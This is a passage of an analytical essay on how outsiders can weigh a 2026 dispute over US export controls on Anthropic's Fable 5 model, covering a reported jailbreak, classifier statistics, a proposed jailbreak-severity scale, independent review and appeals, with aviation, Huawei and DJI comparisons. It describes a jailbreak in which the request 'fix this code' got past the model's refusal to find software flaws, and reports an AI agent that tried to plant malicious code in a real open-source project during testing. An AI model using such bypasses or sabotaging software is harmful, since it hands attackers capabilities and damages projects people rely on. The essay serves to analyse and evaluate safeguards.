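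Anthropic's block rate of over 99% for the new classifier covers Amazon's technique but not its variants. It is also less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying, because a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Anthropic replies that the rare answers that slip through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring might notice someone who tried 100 times. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a security newsletter article, reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure. Anthropic claims only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

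Anthropic does not say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, and even a small increase could matter when few requests use the technique. Suppose 100 of a million coding requests use it, and the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the rest. It would stop 99 of the 100 attempts and about 5,000 harmless requests, so about 98% of these blocked requests would be harmless.

When Fable's classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic lists as able to find the same flaws. If the company's comparison is right, the classifier made almost nobody safer and gave programmers false alarms. Anthropic may have built it mainly to satisfy officials. The classifier is therefore poor evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous, and no evidence that it was harmless.

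Anthropic has support from inside the Commerce Department on the broader question of whether anyone could build a version of Fable that resists every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the department's standards agency, NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every possible prompt. The proof means that no developer could meet a demand for perfect resistance, but it doesn't establish how serious a given bypass is.

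### Rating a jailbreak

Part of the June dispute was about the word "narrow", which Anthropic used and officials had no agreed way to test. The company's proposed remedy is a scale modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and it has four measures:

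- Capability gain: what the jailbreak adds to existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Raters add up the four scores and convert the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. They may then raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has produced a new and critical flaw in widely used software, but not lower it. This rule works against the developers who would use it, which is to Anthropic's credit. However, a score of zero for capability gain ends the rating, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0 regardless of its breadth or ease. Amazon's technique would get CJS-0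 on Anthropic's account of the evidence.

A hypothetical jailbreak shows how much depends on the first measure. Suppose a researcher finds that Fable will look for ways around login checks if the user says the code comes from a programming course. The trick works on most websites but not on other kinds of software, and it usually works on the second try. The researcher needed weeks to find it and has told only the developer. In a trial on 20 flawed websites, the jailbroken model gets into 12 and the best public model into 10. On a scale of 0 to 4 for each measure, a rater might give the jailbreak the scores in the first column below. The other columns change one fact at a time.

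| Measure | As reported | Someone posts it online | Rater compares it with a weak model that gets into 2 | A new public model also gets into 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | 2 | not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 | 3 | not scored |
| Discoverability | 1 | 4 | 1 | not scored |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 9 | CJS-0 |

The jailbroken model behaves identically in all four columns. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021, before any tool could, would rate as severe, but it would rate zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

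Resilient Cyber calls the scale's four measures a solid start but argues that a scale run by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer that an independent standards group run it. It adds that the danger also depends on where a model is running, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do less damage than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's servers. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, had proposed another industry rating system, covering capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

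### How critics can answer

A critic can start by pointing out that Anthropic picked the models, ran the tests and decided what counted as a match. Anthropic says that "every model we tested" succeeded with the exploit code, so it cannot have left out failures there. But it says only that "many" found the flaws, and it does not name Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 among them, so some of those three may have failed. The open letter from security experts helps the company here, because it names several of the same models and its signatories use such tools every day. However, developers are used to having the last word on severity. Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for many of them before release, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that labs listen to reports but contest how serious they are and set their own timetables for fixes.

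A second difficulty is that Amazon's report is private. Moussouris could read it because Anthropic sent it to her. She told Willison (2026), who writes a popular AI blog, that the company was not paying her, but it did choose her. If Anthropic is right about the contents, publishing the report would have done little harm, because it would have shown attackers how to find flaws that were already public, using a method that any current model could match. The company's account therefore undercuts the best reason for keeping the report secret. However, Amazon wrote the report and may not have agreed to its release.

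The objection that small gains add up is harder to answer. If every new model is 10% more useful to attackers than the best tool on sale, no single release will look dangerous, but after ten releases attackers will have tools about 2.6 times as useful. Developers also raise the baseline with their own releases. Five of the eight models that Anthropic names in its exploit comparison are its own, so each model it sells makes the next one easier to defend.

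Anthropic can reply, with good reason, that restricting one model removes only what that model adds. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stay on the market, withdrawing Fable 5 leaves attackers with nearly everything they had. Gains that build up across the industry support a rule that covers every developer, but only weakly support recalling one product.

### Test flights through the ash, April 2010

Airlines once used test flights to try to settle a dispute over a safety restriction. On 14 April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began throwing fine ash high into the air, and the wind carried it over Europe. International guidance was to avoid ash at any concentration, so from 15 April Britain's air traffic controllers refused to handle flights through it, and other countries did the same. The closure was costing British Airways £15 million to £20 million a day, according to *Test flight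 shows blanket restrictions unnecessary, says BA* (Woodman, 2010).

Lufthansa and KLM flew aircraft without passengers on Saturday 17 April and reported no incidents. On Sunday evening British Airways flew a Boeing 747 from Heathrow over the Atlantic to Cardiff, with its chief executive, Willie Walsh, on board. According to Space Daily, the airline first said it would study the results on Monday before drawing any firm conclusion. By Monday afternoon it had announced that the flight showed that "the current blanket restrictions on airspace are unnecessary".

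Few executives would board a plane they expected to crash, so Walsh's presence on the flight suggested that he believed his own claim, but it showed nothing more. The flight itself was weak evidence. Even if ash damaged half of all aircraft, a single flight would have an even chance of returning undamaged. To be 95% sure that ash damages fewer than one flight in 1,000, an airline would need about 3,000 undamaged flights in a row. Even a rate that low would matter, because European airlines make tens of thousands of flights a day. MyJoyOnline also reported evidence against Walsh's claim. A senior Western diplomat said that engineers had found glass-like deposits in the engines of several NATO F-16 fighters that had flown through the cloud.

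A flight that measures ash is much stronger evidence than an uneventful flight without measurements, because engineers can compare the amount of ash with what an engine can tolerate. The CAA's *A history of ash and aviation*, a day-by-day account by Britain's aviation regulator, records that an instrumented aircraft checked the British Airways flight and measured contamination. Engine manufacturers wanted more data before they would accept any safe level of ash. Further instrumented flights on Monday showed low contamination, but the manufacturers still did not all agree. On Tuesday 20 April the CAA set a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air and required airlines to inspect engines and airframes between flights. Nine engine manufacturers publicly backed the limit, and British airspace reopened at ten that night.

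The airlines were right that a ban on flying through any ash was too strict, but a passenger jet's safe landing could not show where to set the limit. Regulators enforced the new limit, and airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland closed when the plume returned between 3 and 5 May and exceeded it. By the time another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in 2011, airlines had to make a safety case before flying through medium or high concentrations of ash.

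The following year, Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues (2011) found support for the regulators' original worry. In *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles*, they examined dry ash collected the day after the explosive eruption began and concluded that concerns for air transport were "well grounded". The grains were harder than an aircraft's windows and aluminium skin, and stayed sharp after two weeks of stirring in water. The glass in them melted completely by about 1,150°C, far below the 1,500°C to 2,000°C inside a jet engine, where molten ash can settle on cooler parts. In 1982, ash from an Indonesian volcano had stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747, and the pilot restarted three of them on the way down.

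This does not quite answer the airlines, because the team showed that the ash was dangerous, while the airlines were disputing whether there was enough of it. The team collected its ash from the ground 55 kilometres from the crater and did not measure how much was in the air over London or Frankfurt. The test flights are also harder to interpret because ash production fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier rate after 18 April. A clean flight that Sunday evening, or a safe reopening on Tuesday, is therefore weak evidence about whether it was safe to fly on the Thursday before. Gislason and colleagues proposed standard laboratory tests for future eruptions, some of which take less than a day per sample, so that officials could judge the ash during a closure.

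### Boeing and the 737 MAX, March 2019

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Less than five months earlier, a Lion Air jet of the same model had crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 on board. Boeing maintained that the aircraft was safe but offered only its confidence as evidence, whereas British Airways had at least offered a flight.

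The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, at first took a similar position, saying it had no data showing the jets were unsafe. By Wednesday 13 March, some 40 countries had barred the plane. Canada joined them that day, citing satellite tracking data that suggested but did not prove similarities between the two crashes, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. The FAA grounded the plane hours later. Boeing recommended suspending the whole fleet out of "an abundance of caution" while repeating its confidence in the aircraft, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*.

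The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the order that grounded the fleet, cites new information from the wreckage about how the Ethiopian jet was configured just after take-off, and refined satellite data on its flight path. The FAA claimed only that the two accidents had "some similarities", which made a shared cause possible and worth investigating. Officials acknowledged that this evidence fell well short of proof.

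Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators later traced both crashes to flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare readings from two sensors.

Boeing would have made the same statement whether or not the crashes had a common cause, so the statement should not have persuaded anyone. The company had been working on a change to MCAS since the Lion Air crash, so it knew which system to suspect. Within days, it could have named the evidence that would point to MCAS in the second crash, such as the position of the tail surface that the software moves, and promised to ask for a grounding if investigators found that evidence.

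## Independent review of the disputed claim

A reviewer can be independent of one party to a dispute and still have a stake in part of the answer. Under international aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes runs the investigation, and the country that built it takes part without being in charge. Neither Boeing nor the FAA therefore got to decide what had caused the two 737 MAX crashes. But the Ethiopian state owns Ethiopian Airlines, which operated one of the jets, and American investigators later complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to what the pilots did.

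No such rule covers AI models. When Anthropic and the government disagreed about Fable 5, each side brought its own reviewers and ignored or dismissed the other's.

### What makes a review independent

An outsider can judge a review by asking who picked the reviewer, who paid for the review, what the reviewer could see, who set the question, and whether the result would have been published whatever it was.

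Who picks the reviewer matters because a company can choose a lenient one. In the earlier example, an outsider gives a company a 34% chance of being right after it objects. Suppose the company picks a reviewer who would approve its claim 95% of the time if the restriction is mistaken and 60% of the time if it is justified. Approval multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the chance to only about 45%, compared with 70% after approval from a neutral tester.

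A reviewer picked by the government is likely to err the other way, against companies. Suppose such a reviewer clears only 40% of the companies that are right and 5% of those that are wrong.

| Who picked the reviewer | Clears the company if the restriction is mistaken | Clears it if the restriction is justified | Chance the company is right after it is cleared | Chance if it is not cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
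| Neither side alone | 90% | 20% | 70% | 6% |
| The company | 95% | 60% | 45% | 6% |
| The government | 40% | 5% | 80% | 24% |

A verdict is more informative when it goes against the reviewer's own side. Clearance by the government's reviewer is better evidence for the company than clearance by a neutral one. If the company's own reviewer finds against it, outsiders should give up on the company as readily as if a neutral reviewer had done so.

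A company rarely publishes a review that goes against it. Suppose it hires three neutral testers without announcing it, has them work separately, and publishes a report only if one of them clears it. If each tester has a 20% chance of clearing a company that is wrong, such a company has a 49% chance of getting at least one clearance (1 − 0.8³). The published report therefore raises the chance that the company is right to 51%, not 70%. Readers cannot see the unpublished reports. A company can deal with this by announcing the review before it starts and giving the reviewer the right to publish.

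The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a study of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had someone repeat a sample of the readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment. It does show that letting plants choose and pay their auditors can corrupt even a measurement far simpler than judging a jailbreak.

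A reviewer who has only read a report about a jailbreak can judge its reasoning, but not how much the jailbreak unlocks. Judging that requires the prompts, the model as it was at the time of the jailbreak, and a version without safeguards to show how much there was to unlock. From the night of 12 June, almost nobody outside Anthropic and the government could run Fable 5, because Anthropic had switched it off for everyone.

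The choice of question can decide the result before anyone runs a test. Anthropic asked whether Amazon's researchers had obtained anything from Fable 5 that they could not get from other models. Officials seem to have asked something broader. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, the danger is whatever the safeguards hold back, and any real weakness in them is serious. A careful reviewer could find that each side was right on its own question.

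### Four reviews of Fable 5

| Reviewer | Picked by | Paid by | Saw | Question | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katie Moussouris | Anthropic | Nobody, she says | Amazon's report | What she made of the report | Yes, by her |
| Signers of the open letter | Themselves | Nobody, as far as is known | Mostly public statements | Whether to lift the order | Yes |
| National Security Agency | The White House | The government | Amazon's findings, perhaps more | Whether users could remove the guardrails | No |
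| CAISI | The government, with Anthropic's cooperation | The government | Old and new safeguards | How strong they were | Only in Anthropic's words |

#### Katie Moussouris

Moussouris runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. She says Anthropic was not paying her. Her account of Amazon's report is the most detailed published.

According to Moussouris, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used both open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The request that got past Fable 5's refusal was "fix this code". Anthropic left out the planted flaws when it described the vulnerabilities as already known. A model may have read about a known flaw during training, but it has to find a newly planted one. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models could still hold, since planted flaws may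 be easy to spot, but its published account does not separate known flaws from planted ones.

Some of what Moussouris reported hurts Anthropic. The model did refuse, and it was possible to get around the refusal with three ordinary words. Kahn (2026) points out in *Fix this code* that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Moussouris answers that defenders need this ability and that calling it a bypass is a mistake.

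Moussouris also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic had a new classifier that, by the company's own measure, nearly always blocked the technique but also blocked more harmless requests. She was too pessimistic about whether the technique could be blocked, but right about the downside. In a later post, after Fable came back, she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails".

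Officials dismissed her for reasons unrelated to the report. They saw her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *They screwed us*, and held it against her that Chris Krebs had praised her. In his first term, Trump fired Krebs as head of the government's cybersecurity agency for contradicting the president's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In these accounts, no official identifies an error in her reading. Kahn takes the Axios story to suggest that her involvement may have helped bring on the export controls, but Axios places the complaint after the models had gone offline.

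There were better reasons to discount her approval. Moussouris spent years renegotiating the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement whose 2013 language on "intrusion software" threatened ordinary security work, and she won exemptions for defenders. Anyone who knew that record could have guessed her view of an export control on a bug-finding model before she read the report. She also signed the open letter against the order. She was quite likely to clear the company either way, so her approval should move an outsider only a little. The facts she reported deserve more weight, because Amazon and the government both had the report and could have contradicted her. It is also hard to argue that she was unqualified, since she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

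#### What joint selection would have changed

In commercial disputes, each party often names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If Anthropic and Commerce had done something similar, officials could have rejected Moussouris before she began her review, and Anthropic could have rejected anyone it thought hostile. Neither side could then easily have called the agreed reviewer partisan, and that reviewer would also have stayed out of the public campaign.

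Such a process takes time, and according to the Anthropic source the company had 90 minutes. The two sides would have needed to agree on a list of reviewers in advance. The order would have shortened that list because it barred foreign nationals from the models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, but its foreign staff could not have returned to check the disputed claim without a licence.

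Officials may have been acting partly on a suspicion about China. If so, an agreed reviewer's finding that Amazon's technique was harmless would have answered only part of their case. But they would have had to say so, and the public would then have learned the rest of it.

#### The open letter

The letter, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", went to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to SC Media. Alex Stamos of the security startup Corridor, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised it. It had about 100 signatures when Kahn wrote on Monday 15 June and nearly 150 a day later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

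The hundred signatures add little evidence on the central fact. Moussouris wrote that colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's report, and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. If each signature independently multiplied the odds by just 1.1, a hundred would multiply them nearly 14,000-fold, but signers who all rely on the same company statement and the same reviewer add almost nothing to each other's evidence. AI Village, which runs hacking contests against AI models at the DEF CON conference, issued a statement with the same weakness. *On Fable and Export Controls* takes its description of the jailbreak from Anthropic's public statement, though the group's own events have shown how guardrails fail. It also grants that Lutnick's worry about determined attackers is reasonable.

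The signers used rival models daily, which lends first-hand support to Anthropic's comparison. But they had also just lost a tool they wanted, which gave them a customer's reason to object.

Stamos may also have read the report. According to TechSpot, he said he had reviewed the underlying research and found "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that justified such a reaction. This conflicts with Moussouris's belief that she was the only outside reader, unless he read it after she wrote. He was more precise about the technical case in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He thought officials were alarmed by Fable's ability to write a proof of concept, which is code showing that a flaw is real, but said only the Mythos models could turn such proofs into fully automatic attacks. He added that nobody could hand Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for every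 bug, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

#### The National Security Agency

The public knows only from press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's strongest technical reviewer, concluded that users could remove the guardrails. But the agency had reportedly wanted export controls before the launch, so an outsider should have expected it to find a danger whether or not there was one. In the table, its verdict counts as a government reviewer's refusal to clear the company, which lowers 34% only to about 24%.

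It is also unclear what the agency found. To "remove the guardrails" could mean rewording one kind of request, as Amazon did, or gaining access to everything Mythos can do. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the second, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Moussouris and Stamos, who say they read the research, do not describe any such access. The NSA may have taken the technique further than Amazon did. If so, its result would be the most important fact in the dispute, and the government has not released it.

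#### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Both sides have invoked CAISI's opinion. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested "both our prior and new safeguards" and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The word "prior" matters most because it suggests that CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, thought this of the safeguards in place on 12 June. If so, the department's own experts disagreed with the premise of its order. By the arithmetic above, a clearance from CAISI could raise the chance that Anthropic was right to about 80%.

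CAISI has not stated this itself. A few days before the order was imposed, officials told the centre to stop publishing its findings. According to a letter from Ted Budd, a Republican senator, the Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on 9 June, the day Fable 5 launched. Budd (2026) asked the White House to release CAISI's research "to the extent possible". Gizmodo names Cairncross, one of the two addressees of the open letter, among the officials who gave the instruction.

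Without a CAISI report, outsiders cannot tell which version of Fable its staff tested, for how long, or whether "extraordinarily strong" was their phrase or Anthropic's summary. Anthropic had just got its model back and would have been foolish to misquote Lutnick's staff, since he could have contradicted it in public. But Lutnick also had a reason to be content with the sentence on 30 June, because he was lifting the controls that day. The endorsement suited both sides, so it is weaker evidence than one that embarrassed its author would be. It seems reasonable to move some way towards Anthropic's position on this evidence, but to stay well short of 80%.

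The government has also relied on CAISI's work, which Kessler cited when he defended the order to the House committee in July. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a smaller role for the centre in the decision. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the evaluations had little influence on a decision that political advisers fought over. If both accounts are right, CAISI had evidence that could have settled the dispute, and the people making the decision made little use of it.

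### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Britain once set up a review that did better on most of these tests. The Chinese company Huawei sold equipment to British telephone networks, and officials feared that the Chinese state might use the equipment to spy or cause disruption. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers could examine its products and source code for the government's benefit. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, who held high-level British security clearances.

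A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded the next year by setting up an oversight board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, with members from government departments, telecoms operators and Huawei. The board published a report every year, and Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

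The reports became more critical of Huawei as the engineers learned more. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks to its networks. In 2019 it repeated this and reported no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, some of them old and vulnerable. The engineers had also struggled to confirm that the source code they examined was the code running in British equipment. Without that confirmation, finding no flaws in the source code would be weak evidence that the equipment was safe. Yet the board reported that Britain's cybersecurity officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

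The review hurt one of Huawei's claims by finding that its products were poorly made, and helped another by finding none of the deliberate back doors that critics had suspected. A consultant chosen by Huawei could not have credibly provided that second finding. The case also complicates the lesson from Gujarat, because Huawei paid for the staff who embarrassed it. But it did not control the question, the board's chair or the decision to publish, which appears to have protected the result.

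Independent review did not protect Huawei's business in Britain from American sanctions. In May 2020 the United States cut the company off from chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment built with substitutes, and in July the government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Accepting review had given the company about ten years of continued sales and a hearing on the evidence, but it could not settle a dispute that by then also concerned American policy towards China.

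### DJI's missing audit

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, asked for a review and did not get one. A US defence law signed on 23 December 2024 gave the national security agencies one year to decide whether equipment from DJI and Autel, another Chinese maker, posed an unacceptable risk. If none did so in time, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to put the equipment on its Covered List, which stops new models from getting the radio approval they need for sale.

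DJI wrote to the agencies during 2025 asking them to begin auditing its products. Weeks before the deadline, the company was still complaining that no audit had started, and no agency has published one. On 22 December 2025, the day before the deadline, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list, relying on an interagency group's finding that such drones posed unacceptable risks. Models already approved could stay on sale. DJI objected that the government had not released the information behind the finding.

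DJI's request for an audit was weak evidence that it had nothing to hide. A guilty company would normally avoid inspectors, but under this law DJI was certain to lose without an audit, so even a guilty company had every reason to ask for one and hope that the inspectors missed something. Outsiders learn more from the episode about the government than about DJI. Officials had a year, a company willing to be audited and a legal duty to decide, yet they banned a whole category of foreign products instead of publishing a finding about DJI's. They may have had good intelligence, but they did not need it, because doing nothing led to the same outcome as finding a danger. If the law had let the restriction lapse when nobody carried out the review, officials would have had a reason to start one.

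### Secret and hazardous evidence

The Fable dispute involved at least three kinds of evidence that cannot be made public: a working jailbreak, intelligence about China, and tests on classified networks. A company can still contest such evidence if someone it trusts can see it.

Governments can give access to reviewers with security clearances, as Britain did at Banbury. This suits technical questions, since a clearance does not stop an engineer from reporting that a product is badly built. But such a review is slow to arrange from scratch, and an expert who depends on the government for a clearance may hesitate to contradict the government.

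Closed hearings go further. Since the late 1990s, some British courts have heard secret evidence with one party out of the room, while a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate argues on that party's behalf. After seeing the secret material, the advocate normally cannot discuss it with that party, which is a serious handicap. Suppose the secret evidence in the June dispute was that a telecoms firm with Chinese ties had access to Mythos. The best answer might be that Anthropic had already cut the firm off, as a source close to the company says it did. An advocate who could not ask Anthropic might never learn this.

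Agreed summaries deal with the handicap. In American criminal trials, judges can let prosecutors replace classified documents with an unclassified summary if the defendant can still mount a proper defence. In an AI dispute, the two sides would agree on a short text that gives the substance of the evidence without revealing its source, and a cleared reviewer would settle the text if they could not agree. For the China suspicion, the summary might state what sort of organisation had access, whether it gained that access through Anthropic's partner programme or by theft, when the access ended, and how confident officials were. Officials released no such summary. Albergotti noted that it was unclear how the White House had learned of the issue, which organisation was involved, or how it had gained access.

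A leak is a bad substitute for a summary. In June The Economist reported that Mythos had broken into "almost all" of the NSA's classified systems within hours during a controlled test. According to Tom's Hardware, the NSA's director had told Senator Mark Warner this, and Warner had told the magazine. But the report concerned Mythos, whose danger Anthropic never disputed. Outsiders needed to know whether the NSA had made Fable do the same thing. One sentence in an agreed summary could have told them without helping an attacker.

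The jailbreak was the easiest to handle. Security researchers routinely keep a flaw private until the maker has fixed it, then publish the details. Moussouris had published the key prompt by 15 June, and by July Anthropic had a classifier against the technique. After that, most of the risk in releasing Amazon's report was gone.

### Who could carry out a review

A review needs people who can test a frontier model, and in the United States few of them work outside the companies. Transformer puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, a third of which is its share of a loan. Anthropic's latest funding round raised $65 billion, according to Herrera and Nolan, which is more than 4,000 times as much. CAISI does have respected researchers, including Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, and it has long had access to Anthropic's work. Anthropic says that CAISI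 and AISI tested several versions of its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

CAISI has been less independent. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days, apparently partly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

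The government is also making its testing more secret. According to Budd, an executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers. The wider framework for judging new models is also secret. After the legal group Protect Democracy sued to see it, the government released 132 pages that revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. A developer that fails one of these tests may have to contest a result it cannot read.

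Britain's AISI is better placed than CAISI, with nearly six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer also reports that the published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. But AISI has no power to demand access. When AISI tested Anthropic's models with internet access and without the company's cyber safeguards, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that it later withheld a new model from AISI before launch. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons, but a reviewer that a developer can shut out is a weak check on that developer.

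AISI also belongs to a network of government institutes from ten countries and blocs, including Japan, Singapore and the United States. The network finished its first guidance on good testing practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared testing methods would make it easier for a government and a developer to accept a tester from a third country.

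Private testers such as FAR.AI bring expertise, but the developers usually hire them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims in general still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. The federation wants a separate body to accredit evaluators and fund them, much as the researchers in Gujarat paid auditors from a central pool. Under a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, CAISI would license independent auditors, and frontier developers would need to have one but would not have to follow its recommendations.

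The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, already asks them to bring in qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions. Illinois passed the first American state law requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

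An annual audit will not settle a sudden dispute, but the auditor will already have the contracts, the access and some knowledge of how the safeguards work, so a developer facing an order could ask for a verdict within days. How much that verdict counts will depend on the same points as any other review. If the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and holds the only copy of the report, an Illinois audit will count for about as much as the hand-picked reviewer who raised the figure from 34% to 45%.

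## How appeals work in medicine, aviation and banking

An appeal goes to someone who can lift a restriction, whereas an independent tester can only tell the public that a company is right. Drug makers, pilots and banks can all appeal against safety decisions, and they mostly lose. Published success rates range from zero for the first 24 pilots who contested emergency orders under a law passed in 2000 to one in five for banks. An outsider needs to know how each appeal works to judge how much these losses count against the companies and pilots.

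### The five settings

Appeals differ in who decides them, how quickly, and on what evidence. They also differ in how wrong the original decision must be for the appeal body to overturn it (the standard of review), and in whether the restriction stays in force during the appeal.

An appeal may go to the supervisor of the official who imposed the restriction, to another agency or to a judge. Supervisors have reasons to back their staff, so winning an appeal to one is much more informative than losing. The same applies to the reviewer picked by the government in the earlier example.

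A fast ruling limits the damage from a mistaken restriction, but five days is too short to test a disputed technical claim properly. A slow ruling may arrive after the product has lost its market. Companies that expect a late ruling will not appeal, so outsiders can learn little from the absence of an appeal.

The evidence an appeal body considers, which lawyers call the record, may be open or closed. If it is closed, the body considers only what the agency had when it decided, so a company can lose despite having a convincing new test. Outsiders will then learn only that the test came too late.

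The standard of review probably matters most. Suppose a deferential reviewer overturns 15% of mistaken restrictions and 1% of justified ones. In the same example, a win would raise the company's chance of being right from 34% to 88%, because such a reviewer almost never sides with a company that is wrong. A loss would lower it only to 30%. With the neutral testers, a win raised it to 70% and a loss lowered it to 6%. Deference therefore makes wins more informative and losses less so, but only if the reviewer is judging whether the restriction was mistaken. Courts often judge whether the agency explained itself properly, so a company can win because officials explained a sound decision badly.

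If a restriction lapses during an appeal, a company that is sure to lose may appeal just to delay the restriction. A product that earns 10 units a month brings in 60 over a six-month appeal, however weak the case. If the restriction stays in force, a company gains nothing by delaying, so an appeal is a better sign that it expects to win. But this rule also hurts companies that are right, and some will accept conditions they think are unjustified so they can start selling again.

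### Medicine

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that stops a company from starting or continuing a trial on people. Officials can impose one by telephone. Under FDA regulations, they must first try to resolve the problem with the company unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, and they must give the company a written explanation within 30 days. The trial stays stopped whether the company addresses the concerns, in which case the agency has 30 days to reply, or disputes them.

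Companies can dispute the FDA's clinical holds and refusals to approve a drug through formal dispute resolution. The appeal goes to the supervisor of the employee who made the decision, according to the FDA's *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution*, and a company that loses can appeal to the next level up. The supervisor decides from the existing file, and new data goes back to the original reviewers. The agency aims to answer nine in ten appeals within 30 days. A refused drug stays off the market during the appeal. By contrast, the makers of Avastin and Makena kept selling their drugs for the disputed uses while the FDA held hearings on withdrawing approval.

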